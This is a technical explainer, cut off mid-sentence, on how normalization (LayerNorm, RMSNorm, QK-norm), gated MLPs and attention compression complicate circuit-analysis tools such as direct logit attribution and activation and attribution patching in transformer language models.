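# How normalization, gating and attention compression complicate the interpretability of transformers

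## The transformer as a sum of parts, and what circuit tools assume

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers break a model into pieces, work out what each piece does, and test their explanation by altering the pieces. They developed many of their tools for language models on the GPT-2 family, which OpenAI released in 2019, and on small models with similar architectures. These tools treat a model's output as a sum of separate contributions. Later language models normalize, gate and compress their internal signals in ways that make the sum harder to take apart, though the added difficulty depends on the design.

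### From tokens to logits

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It looks up each token $t_i$ in an embedding matrix $W_E$ to get a vector, and GPT-2-style models add a second vector $p_i$ for the token's position:

$$x_i = W_E[t_i] + p_i$$

This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later block adds its output. In each layer an attention block reads the stream and adds its result; a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then reads the updated stream and adds its own:

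$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the blocks exchange information only by writing to it and reading from it. An attention block is itself a sum of several heads that work independently. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Bias terms aside, its final vector $r$ at any position is therefore the sum of 157 vectors, namely the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs:

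$$r = x^{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} a^{h} + \sum_{\text{layers}} m^{l}$$

An unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns $r$ into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

In the best-known worked example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that produce "Mary" after prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call this task indirect object identification. They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

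Attention heads do most of the visible work here, because they move information between positions. Each head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. At position $i$ it adds to the stream

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from position $j$. For a given attention pattern $A$, the head is a linear map of the stream, which makes it convenient to study.

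In the Mary sentence, a few late heads carry out the last step by attending from the final "to" to "Mary" and writing a vector that raises the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues named them name movers and used the weights to check that they copy names. They passed the stream at each name through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding, and tested whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of cases for the name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. Earlier in the model, duplicate-token heads respond to the second "John", and S-inhibition heads (S for subject) write into the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". The full account has 26 heads in seven classes, including some that lower the right answer's logit.

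An MLP block works on one position at a time. It is a sum over neurons,

$$m = \sum_k \phi(w_k \cdot x + b_k)\, v_k$$

where $w_k$ is the direction that neuron $k$ reads, $v_k$ the vector it writes, and $\phi$ a nonlinear function (GELU in GPT-2) that lets large positive inputs through and suppresses negative ones. The nonlinearity rules out the multiplying-through of matrices that works for attention. The output side stays simple, since $W_U v_k$ gives the effect of the neuron on the logits per unit of activation. The Mary circuit has little to add about neurons. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs when they mapped the heads, although the model could no longer do the task once they knocked out every MLP after the first layer.

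These formulas omit one operation. Before every block reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu(x))^2}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the vector's $d$ entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Most newer models use RMSNorm, which drops the mean and the bias:

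$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

In both cases $\sigma(x)$ is the normalization scale. It depends on the whole vector, so neither operation is linear. Accounts of the residual stream usually leave normalization out. Elhage and colleagues ignore it in their main equations and treat it in an appendix. Two surveys also omit it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leave it out of their notation on the grounds that it is close to an affine map for a fixed input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, say in a footnote that they drop it for clarity.

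### The standard tools

How much does one head's output vector move the logits by itself? *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) gives the usual definition of this direct effect. One subtracts the component's output $c$ from the final residual stream, recomputes nothing in between, and takes the difference in logits. With $N$ for the final normalization,

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = W_U N(r) - W_U N(r - c)$$

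Direct logit attribution estimates the same quantity more cheaply. It freezes the scale, that is, it treats the value of $\sigma(r)$ recorded on the original run as a constant, and projects $c$ onto the logits. For the Mary prompt, let $u$ be the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John", with $\gamma$ and the mean subtraction already folded in. Then

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{u \cdot c}{\sigma(r)}$$

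This decomposition is appealing because it divides the whole logit difference among the components. Suppose a name mover's output has a projection of 8 on $u$, an opposing head's has −3, the projections of the other 155 vectors add up to 9, and the scale is 4. Dividing by the scale gives scores of 2, −0.75 and 2.25, which add up to the logit difference of 3.5.

A component's share in the sum does not prove that the component matters. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studies a four-layer model in which later components erase the output of a first-layer head. Direct logit attribution gave this head a high score on four prompts chosen to align with the head's output. Feeding the head unrelated text left the score unchanged, so the score reflected nothing about the prompt.

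Activation patching avoids this trap by intervening. One runs the Mary prompt and a second prompt with other names, replaces one activation in the first run with its value from the second, lets the model recompute everything downstream, and reads off the change in the logit difference. If $M$ is the logit difference as a function of the activation $a$, and $\delta$ is the gap between the two prompts' values, the result is

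$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refinement that passes the replaced value along chosen routes only. They patched the route from each head to the logits and found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) were the main positive contributors. Their "direct" route still runs through later MLPs, so it is less strict than the direct effect defined above.

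Ordinary patching measures a total effect, which includes the rest of the model's response to the patch, and that response can be large. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared total and direct effects in a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. Ablating a layer usually did less damage than the layer's direct contribution suggested. They had expected at least as much, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one increased its contribution and partly compensated. GPT-2 small behaves similarly on the Mary task, where backup name movers take over when the regular ones are ablated. A small patching effect is therefore weak evidence that a component was idle.

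Patching is also slow. The Mary prompt has 14 tokens, so covering every head at every position takes 2,016 separate runs, and larger models and datasets multiply the bill. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot \delta$$

This is the first term of a Taylor expansion. *AtP* (2024) puts the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass for all components on a prompt pair. The price is an error, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write as

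$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. One might expect the curvature to come mainly from the patched neuron's own activation function. They found otherwise. Across three model families the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the local component, with almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.04), and correcting by local curvature made the estimates worse than leaving them alone. So the error depends on what lies downstream, and a change of architecture there can alter the reliability of a score for a component that has not changed at all.

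In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error on GPT-2, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Averaging over more prompts will not remove a recurring error, but a few exact measurements can.

Circuit discovery applies these scores to the whole model. It represents the model as a directed graph, with heads and MLP blocks (or single neurons) as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output can enter another's input. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that produces a given behaviour. Automated methods score every edge and keep those with high scores. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the first-order formula to edges, where $\delta$ is now the change in what one node sends to another.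 This scores every edge from the same three passes. A later variant, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs to reduce the linearization error.

Researchers now apply these methods to models much newer than GPT-2. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models, which have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. They used EAP-IG and a method that replaces the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules that distribute an output score backwards among inputs while trying to keep the total constant. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped with a Jaccard index (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit) of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at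 0.56, and shared MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between tasks. The disagreement between methods is more troubling, because they differ mainly in how they carry a signal back through the model's nonlinear parts.

### Five assumptions and the designs that strain them

Circuit tools assume that contributions add. Direct logit attribution relies on this assumption most, because its scores can be read as shares only if removing one vector leaves the effects of the other 156 unchanged.

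Attribution patching assumes that effects are locally linear. It extrapolates from a slope, so it is accurate only if the slope holds over the whole distance between the two prompts. Zhang and Wang count LayerNorm "in its operating regime" among the roughly linear parts of the network, but that claim needs checking.

Circuit tools take the graph of possible connections as known, so they give no score to an edge that is missing from it. In GPT-2 small, the query of name mover head 9.9 can receive input from the embedding, 108 earlier heads and 9 earlier MLP blocks. The MLP in the same layer can also receive input from that layer's 12 heads.

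A head is a separable unit. Head 9.9 has its own queries, keys and values, so patching its keys leaves its neighbours untouched.

An attention head can read any earlier token directly. At "to", the name movers read "Mary" from 12 tokens back, and in GPT-2 they could still do so if "Mary" were at the far end of the context.

GPT-2 satisfies the last three exactly, but it violates additivity through LayerNorm, and linearity through LayerNorm, softmax and GELU. Newer designs add further violations of these two and break the others for the first time. SwiGLU neurons multiply two functions of the input. Parallel blocks give attention and the MLP the same input, which removes the edges from a layer's heads to its own MLP. Grouped-query attention (GQA) makes several query heads share one set of keys and values, and multi-head latent attention (MLA) builds the keys and values of all heads from one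 small vector per token. Sliding-window attention restricts a head to a fixed number of recent tokens. The field's standard example, the Mary prompt, cannot reveal this problem because it fits within even the shortest window in current use, which is 128 tokens.

Current open models combine several of these designs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model of 1.61 billion parameters with RMSNorm, SwiGLU, GQA and a 512-token window. This combination strains every assumption except that the graph is known. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model of 7.39 billion parameters that also uses RMSNorm, SwiGLU and GQA, and has a 128-token window in 27 of its 32 layers. The model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) has three local layers with a 2,048-token window before each global layer, and its 32 query heads share 2 key-value heads. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alternates full attention with 128-token windows, according to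 *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026). *Cracks in the Foundation*, by Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), reports that Olmo 3 has three layers with a 4,096-token window for each global layer, and that Qwen3 uses GQA. DeepSeek-V3, which Barez and colleagues cite from its 2025 report, uses MLA.

Some models go further than the six designs in the table. ZGCM-1 and Muse Glimmer 30B also multiply attention outputs by a gate, so a head is no longer linear in the residual stream even with the attention pattern held fixed. MiniMax-M3 keeps dense attention in only 3 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

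New models also often borrow their designs from earlier ones. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) counted 48 language-model architectures that the Hugging Face transformers library added in 2025, and found that 39 reuse existing code for at least two of the three main blocks (attention, feed-forward and the layer that joins them). Llama is the most frequent source. Some of this reuse reflects how the library's maintainers write code, but a tool that fails on one Llama-style block is still likely to fail on many models.

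| Design | Assumption it strains most | Open models, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Contributions add | *OPEN-1B*, *ZGCM-1*, Qwen3 (all three also normalize queries and keys) |
| SwiGLU | Effects are locally linear | *OPEN-1B*, *ZGCM-1*, *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| Parallel blocks | The graph is known | None listed; *OPEN-1B* runs attention first, then the MLP |
| GQA (query heads : key-value heads) | A head is separable | gpt-oss-120b (64:8), *Muse Glimmer 30B* (32:2), *ZGCM-1* (32:8), *OPEN-1B* (16:4), Qwen3 |
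| MLA | A head is separable | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Sliding window (tokens) | Any earlier token is directly readable | gpt-oss-120b (128), *ZGCM-1* (128), *OPEN-1B* (512), *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2,048), Olmo 3 (4,096) |

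## How LayerNorm and RMSNorm break additive attribution

The division by the normalization scale is the only step in LayerNorm that interferes with attribution. The mean subtraction and the learned weight and bias can be merged into neighbouring matrices without changing what the model computes.

### What folds away

Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix, $C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and applying the weight amounts to multiplying by a diagonal one. Suppose the next block multiplies its input by $W$ and adds $b$. Then

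$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) + b = \big[W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\big]\,\frac{x}{\sigma(x)} + \big[W\beta + b\big]$$

Neither bracket depends on the input, so researchers can compute both once and store them in place of the original weights, a step called folding. They can also apply $C$ to everything that writes to the stream, which keeps the stream's mean at zero. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are then the same operation, so one analysis covers both.

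Folding moves the bias, but it still adds a fixed amount to the logits that belongs to no head or MLP. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, found that on Mary prompts the folded bias of GPT-2 small raises the logit for "John" relative to "Mary" by about 1, when the whole logit difference is only about 3. This effect cancels when averaged over pairs of prompts in which the names swap roles.

The remaining step maps $x$ to $x/\sigma(x)$. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number multiplies $\sigma(x)$ by the same number, so the map keeps the direction of the stream and discards its length. The stream is a sum of many vectors, and the length of that sum determines how much each vector contributes to the normalized output.

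### The Jacobian

The derivative of this map shows how normalization treats a small change in the stream. For RMSNorm, $\sigma^2 = x^\top x/d$, so $\nabla\sigma = x/(d\sigma)$. Leaving out the learned weight, the quotient rule gives

$$J = \frac{1}{\sigma}I - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,x\,(\nabla\sigma)^\top = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)$$

The last step uses $d\sigma^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2$. The matrix $xx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ projects onto $x$, so $J$ removes the component of a change along $x$ and divides the rest by $\sigma$. A small change along $x$ has no effect because it scales $\lVert x\rVert$ and $\sigma$ by the same factor, while a small change perpendicular to $x$ has the same effect as if $\sigma$ were frozen.

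For the output of a single head this matters little. Two unrelated vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so most of the head's output survives the projection. Patching the whole stream is different. Suppose one replaces the final stream $r$ of one prompt with the stream $r'$ of another, where the two have equal length and meet at an angle $\theta$. Let $L$ and $L'$ be their logit differences. Attribution patching then gives

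$$\hat\Delta = u^\top J\,(r' - r) = L' - L\cos\theta$$

while the true change is $L' - L$. With $L = -3$, $L' = 3$ and $\cos\theta = 0.5$, the estimate is 4.5 and the truth is 6. The error disappears only when the two streams point the same way or $L$ is zero.

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on the Mary task in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching worked well for head outputs and most layer outputs, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. The poor result for the residual stream near the last layer was surprising because little besides normalization lies between that point and the logits. But normalization is unlikely to be the main cause at every depth, because attribution patching was no more accurate in the version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

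### An example with two vectors

Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream is the sum of two contributions, $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$, and a logit reads the first coordinate after RMSNorm. The sum is $r = (3, 4)$ and its scale is $\sqrt{25/2} \approx 3.54$, so the logit is $3/3.54 \approx 0.85$. Freezing the scale assigns all of this to $a$ and nothing to $b$, whose first coordinate is zero.

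Removing $b$ changes the stream to $(3, 0)$, which reduces the scale to $\sqrt{9/2} = 2.12$ and raises the logit to $3/2.12 = 1.41$. So $b$ was lowering the logit by 0.57, even though it has no component in the logit's readout direction. The gradient reflects this effect. At $r$ it is $(0.18, -0.14)$, and multiplying it by each contribution gives 0.54 for $a$ and −0.54 for $b$.

| Contribution | Frozen scale | Gradient times contribution | Direct effect (removal) |
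|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| $b$ | 0 | −0.54 | −0.57 |
| Sum | 0.85 | 0 | 0.28 |

The frozen-scale scores sum to the logit but don't capture the effect of $b$. The gradient scores come close to the effect of $b$, but they sum to zero, as they always do when $J r = 0$. Layer-wise relevance propagation must also handle this collapse to zero. The direct effects are correct for each removal on its own, but they sum to a third of the logit because removing $b$ changes the contribution of $a$.

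A formula connects the first and last columns. Let $L$ be the logit and let $g = \sigma(r)/\sigma(r - c)$ be the factor by which everything else grows when one removes component $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = g\,\mathrm{DLA}(c) - (g - 1)\,L$$

For $b$, $g$ is 5/3 and the attribution is zero, which leaves $-\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.85 = -0.57$. The size of $g$ follows from the geometry:

$$\frac{1}{g^2} = 1 - \frac{2\,r\cdot c - \lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

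Removing a component therefore enlarges the others whenever $2\,r\cdot c$ exceeds $\lVert c\rVert^2$, which is true for any component perpendicular to the rest of the stream. Removing a component that points against the rest can shrink the others instead.

In a large model $g$ is usually close to 1. If the 157 vectors that make up GPT-2 small's final stream had equal lengths and were all perpendicular, removing one would enlarge the others by 0.3%. Even this small change can matter, because the second term of the formula multiplies the whole logit. Suppose a head's attribution is 0.05 for a logit of 15. Removing the head takes away 0.05, but enlarging the other vectors adds back 0.048, so the head's direct effect is only 0.002. This helps explain why *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found an average gap of 49% between attributions and direct effects in GPT-2 small.

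### Every component reaches every later one

GPT-2 small normalizes the residual stream 25 times at each position, twice in each layer and once before the unembedding. A head in the first layer adds its output before 24 of these normalizations. The output therefore changes the scale used in each of them, which changes the input to every later block at that position, even if none of those blocks uses the direction of the head's output.

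At the final normalization, a change in scale multiplies all logits by the same factor, which preserves their order. Earlier in the model, dividing by a smaller scale before an attention block enlarges queries and keys, which widens the differences between attention scores and concentrates attention on fewer tokens. Before an MLP, a change in scale moves each neuron's input to a different point on the GELU curve. A first-layer head can therefore alter what later heads attend to by changing only the length of the residual stream.

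Normalization complicates the graph used for circuit discovery. Strictly speaking, nearly every node has an edge to every later node, because it affects each later normalization scale. Most of these edges are weak, and automated methods drop them. This is reasonable if their effects are small and point in different directions, but a circuit that leaves out many components can omit their combined effect on the scale.

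### Self-repair through the scale

The backup name movers of GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which a model makes up for part of what an ablation removes. Until 2024, researchers looked for the cause in the heads and MLPs that come after the ablated part. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that normalization can cause self-repair even when those later components don't compensate.

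One study ablated individual heads in several model families by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. The clearest evidence comes from the Pythia models, which use parallel blocks, so only the final normalization follows a head in the last layer. If frozen-scale attribution fully captured such a head's effect, ablating the head would lower the logit by exactly its attribution, but in Pythia-1B the logit often fell by less.

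The reason is the factor $g$. Rushing and Nanda tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of a million tokens to which it contributed most. Ablating the head reduced the final scale on 91% of these tokens. Replacing its output with its average did so on 99%, and replacing it with zeros did so on all of them. They suggest that components favouring the same token tend to have outputs that point the same way, so removing one shortens the residual stream vector. When they replaced another last-layer head's output with zeros, the logit of the correct token sometimes rose, even though the head had been supporting that token.

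For each token, Rushing and Nanda divided the repair due to the normalization scale by the head's direct effect and capped the result between 0 and 100%. The average was around 30% across many layers, which they regard more as an indication of direction than as a precise measurement. The figure is easy to misread because they elsewhere describe it as a share of self-repair rather than of the direct effect, and because the cap at 0 hides tokens on which the scale made the loss worse.

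Later measurements on specific tasks have given the scale a smaller role. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, set up an exact account of what happens in GPT-2 XL when they zero the heads that retrieve the right name on the Mary task. The gap between the contribution they removed and the drop they observed splits into three terms:

$$\text{repair} = R + B + N$$

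Here $R$ is the change in heads that normally suppress the answer, $B$ is the change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the part due to the final normalization. With ten heads ablated, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Suppression heads contributed 0.32 of this, other components 0.51, and normalization the remaining 0.14 or so, about a seventh of the total. $N$ never exceeded 0.21 logits. Beyond about 140 ablated heads, it became slightly negative and added to the damage.

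Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the scale explanation on a true-or-false task. They found one or two neurons that account for much of a model's verdict and gradually shifted their activations towards the values they take on statements with the opposite truth value. Later neurons that had opposed the correct verdict began to support it. In Qwen2.5, one neuron's contribution on true statements went from −2.86 to +4.08. A change of scale cannot cause this reversal, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number, which preserves its sign.

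They also bounded the scale's share of the response for one such neuron in each of three models. The share was at most 4.5%, and in half of the cases the scale's effect was in the wrong direction. In Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the final scale grew on true statements as the intervention became stronger, which shrank the surviving contributions to as little as 0.93 of their normal size in Gemma 2 and 0.89 in Qwen2.5. The scale can grow because the intervention replaces one vector with another instead of just removing it, so the residual stream vector can end up longer.

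A direct test is to hold the scale fixed during the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this after ablating the name movers, and the backup heads keep 81% of the growth they show when the scale can change. The average contribution of the remaining heads appears flat when the scale can change but falls when it is frozen, because the change in scale had enlarged their contributions and hidden the decline. Freezing the scale also made the known backups easier to tell from other heads, raising the separation score from 0.941 to 0.983 (1 would be perfect).

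The 30% and 4.5% results conflict less than they appear to, because they use different metrics. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of the correct token, while Gupta and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues measured differences between the logits of competing answers. The enlargement adds $(g-1)L$ to a metric of value $L$, so with $g = 1.02$ a logit of 15 gains 0.3 and a logit difference of 3.5 gains 0.07. Circuit work mostly uses logit differences, so the smaller figures are the better guide there. The scale can still matter when the metric is a single logit or when the ablation uses zeros, a method Rushing and Nanda advise against.

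### Confidence neurons

In the two-vector example, $b$ has no component along the direction that the logit measures, and its only effect is to make the logit smaller. Some neurons in language models work the same way. Earlier studies had found neurons in GPT-2's last MLP with large output weights but almost no direct influence on the logits, and called them entropy neurons. This was odd because training penalizes large weights, so the weights presumably served some purpose. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how these neurons work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

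GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues computed its singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions. The values drop almost to zero around the 755th. A vector in the last dozen or so directions hardly changes any logit, but it still counts in full towards the length of the residual stream. Confidence neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

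When such a neuron fires, the scale rises and all logits shrink by the same factor. Suppose the scale is 4 and the logit difference between the top two tokens is 3.5, which makes the first about 33 times as probable as the second. If the neuron adds a perpendicular vector with a root mean square of 3, the scale becomes $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$, the difference falls to 2.8, and the ratio drops to about 16. The tokens stay in the same order, but the distribution is flatter. If the neuron fires less than usual, the distribution sharpens.

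To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the final normalization scale allowed to change and once with it frozen. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed greatly for six confidence neurons. For some of those six, freezing the scale removed all but a small fraction of the effect. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, the last two of which use RMSNorm.

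These neurons also respond to context. When text repeats, induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict the same continuation. Stolfo and colleagues found that confidence neurons make the model less sure of such predictions, which limits the loss when the repetition ends. Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it freezes the LayerNorm scale, through which the neurons act. In the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, the same neurons have no effect, which is further evidence that they act through the scale.

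Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this mechanism in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the stream as a combination of many learned features. In a late layer, 0.4% of the features aligned noticeably with directions that barely affect the unembedding's output, and three quarters of these were active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Removing one of them from the stream changed the entropy of the predictions far more than removing random features did, but the change shrank substantially when the RMSNorm scale was frozen. Other features in the same directions had little influence on entropy, so a feature can write to these directions without regulating confidence.

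The mechanism does not seem to explain how later training changes a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions that were trained further. The two share most of their confidence neurons, and the shared neurons have very similar output weights. But this comparison concerns the weights, and the same neurons could still fire more or less strongly after the extra training. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up the connection with induction heads and considers whether these neurons help control copying from the context.

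### Normalized queries and keys

Newer models also normalize inside the attention block. With QK-norm, a head divides each query and key by its root mean square before taking their dot products. Engineers add this step to keep attention scores from growing during training.

The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ contains two scales, $\sigma(x_i)$ and $\sigma(x_j)$, from the normalization in front of the block. A common solution is to start from the normalized stream. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this, then treats $W_Q^\top W_K$ as one fixed matrix per head and splits it into interactions between pairs of smaller learned pieces. Biases and rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions, also complicate the use of a fixed matrix. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) handles them by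 transforming the token vectors so that a single matrix per head still gives the correct score.

QK-norm changes the expression to

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top\,\Gamma_q \Gamma_k\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\sigma(W_Q x_i)\,\sigma(W_K x_j)}$$

where $\Gamma_q$ and $\Gamma_k$ are diagonal matrices of learned weights and rotary encoding, if present, adds a rotation between them. The learned weights fold into the QK circuit. The two scales in the denominator do not, because they vary with the token and the head. So the QK circuit remains a fixed bilinear form, but only up to one number per query and one per key.

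All scores from position $i$ share the query's scale, so that scale controls how sharply the head focuses. The key's scale is specific to position $j$ and affects how that token competes with the others. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) describes the lengths of queries and keys in these terms and argues that QK-norm suppresses much of the information they carry. According to *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), QK-norm removes the input vector's length from the score, leaving the learned weights to control the overall size. These weights can still grow during training if larger scores are needed.

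The lost information may matter for performance. Bertsch and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in architecture. When they moved the Olmo 3 design's normalization to the more usual position before each block and removed QK-norm, its score on a long-context benchmark rose by 6 points. Because both features changed, this result does not isolate the effect of QK-norm, but they found that whether a model used QK-norm mattered more than which variant it used.

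QK-norm has one advantage for interpretability. In a model without query and key biases, doubling $x_i$ doubles both $W_Q x_i$ and the scale it is divided by, so the length of the stream cancels out of the score. A component can then influence a head's attention only through directions that the head's own query or key matrix reads. This removes part of the interference through the stream's scale, though that interference still affects values and MLPs. However, contributions no longer add up within the head. If two earlier components each supply part of a query, removing one enlarges the other, exactly as with $a$ and $b$.

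Only the per-head version, which Qwen3 and Gemma 3 use, has that advantage. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 divide the queries of all heads by a single scale, computed before the model splits them into heads, and do the same for keys. If 32 heads have queries of equal size and one head's query becomes four times as large, the shared scale rises by a factor of $\sqrt{(31 + 16)/32} = 1.21$, and the scores of the other 31 heads shrink by about 17%. Patching one head's query before this normalization therefore changes the other heads' scores too, which patching after it avoids.

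The same token-dependent scale also causes a problem in attention compression. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by storing one compressed vector $c_j$ per token. It avoids expanding $c_j$ into a key by folding the expansion matrix into the query side, which works only if that matrix is fixed. Wang, Xie and Ji (2026) found in *MLAfication* that key normalization blocks this step when they convert existing models to latent attention. The learned normalization weight can be folded in, but the scale of each key differs from token to token, so no fixed matrix can absorb it.

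One conversion method replaces the normalization scale with its average over a calibration set, which is a form of freezing. In Qwen3-8B, the average for one head stayed between 0.82 and 0.83 for contexts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, but the scales for individual tokens may still be far from that average. The converted model also receives further training, which can compensate for the difference between the average and the actual scales.

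There is also an exact solution. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, store the inverse scale as one extra number per token for each group of heads that shares keys. The score is then a fixed bilinear form in the query and the compressed vector, multiplied by two scalars:

$$s_{ij} = (\tilde q_i \cdot c_j)\;\alpha^q_i\,\alpha^k_j$$

In a typical configuration, the extra numbers take up 1.6% as much memory as the compressed vectors, and they slowed decoding by less than 2% in tests. Circuit analysis can use the same separation by examining the fixed form once per head and recording the two scalars on every run. However, the recorded values cannot show how an intervention would change the scalars.

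### Normalized block outputs

Some models normalize what a block writes. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do this in addition to normalizing the block's input, while OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 normalize only the output. An attention layer then updates the stream as

$$x' = x + \gamma \odot \frac{\sum_h a^h}{\sigma\!\left(\sum_h a^h\right)}$$

The vector the attention layer writes is still a sum over heads, but each head's contribution depends on the outputs of all the other heads in the layer, because normalization scales their sum to a root mean square of 1 before applying the learned weight.

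Removing one vector changes the others more here than at the final normalization, because fewer vectors share the scale. In a layer of eight heads with equal and perpendicular outputs, removing one output enlarges the other seven by 7%, compared with 0.3% for removing one of 157 vectors at the final normalization. The effect is larger when the outputs are uneven. If one head writes a vector of length 10 and the rest together write a perpendicular vector of length 1, removing the large one makes the contribution of the rest ten times as big. An apparent strong response from backup heads could therefore be the normalization step amplifying outputs that have not changed.

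Gradients have a related weakness in such a layer, because the Jacobian removes changes along the block's total output, which points in almost the same direction as the dominant head's output. Attribution patching therefore gives a score near zero to a patch that mainly lengthens or shortens that head's output. The score is correct for a small change, since the layer still writes nearly the same vector, but badly wrong for removing the head altogether.

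Direct logit attribution still works arithmetically if one freezes the block's scale and the final scale and divides by both. In GPT-2, heads in the same layer cannot affect one another's contributions to the residual stream, so circuit tools draw no edges between them. But with output normalization, each head's contribution depends on every other head in the layer, and each neuron's contribution depends on every other neuron in the MLP.

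## Treating the normalization scale as a constant

The commonest way to make contributions add up again is to stop the scale from changing. Researchers run the model on a prompt, store the scale of every normalization at every token position, and from then on divide by the stored numbers instead of computing new ones. For the 14-token Mary prompt in GPT-2 small, that means 25 × 14 = 350 numbers. If $\sigma_0$ is a stored scale, the LayerNorm it belongs to becomes

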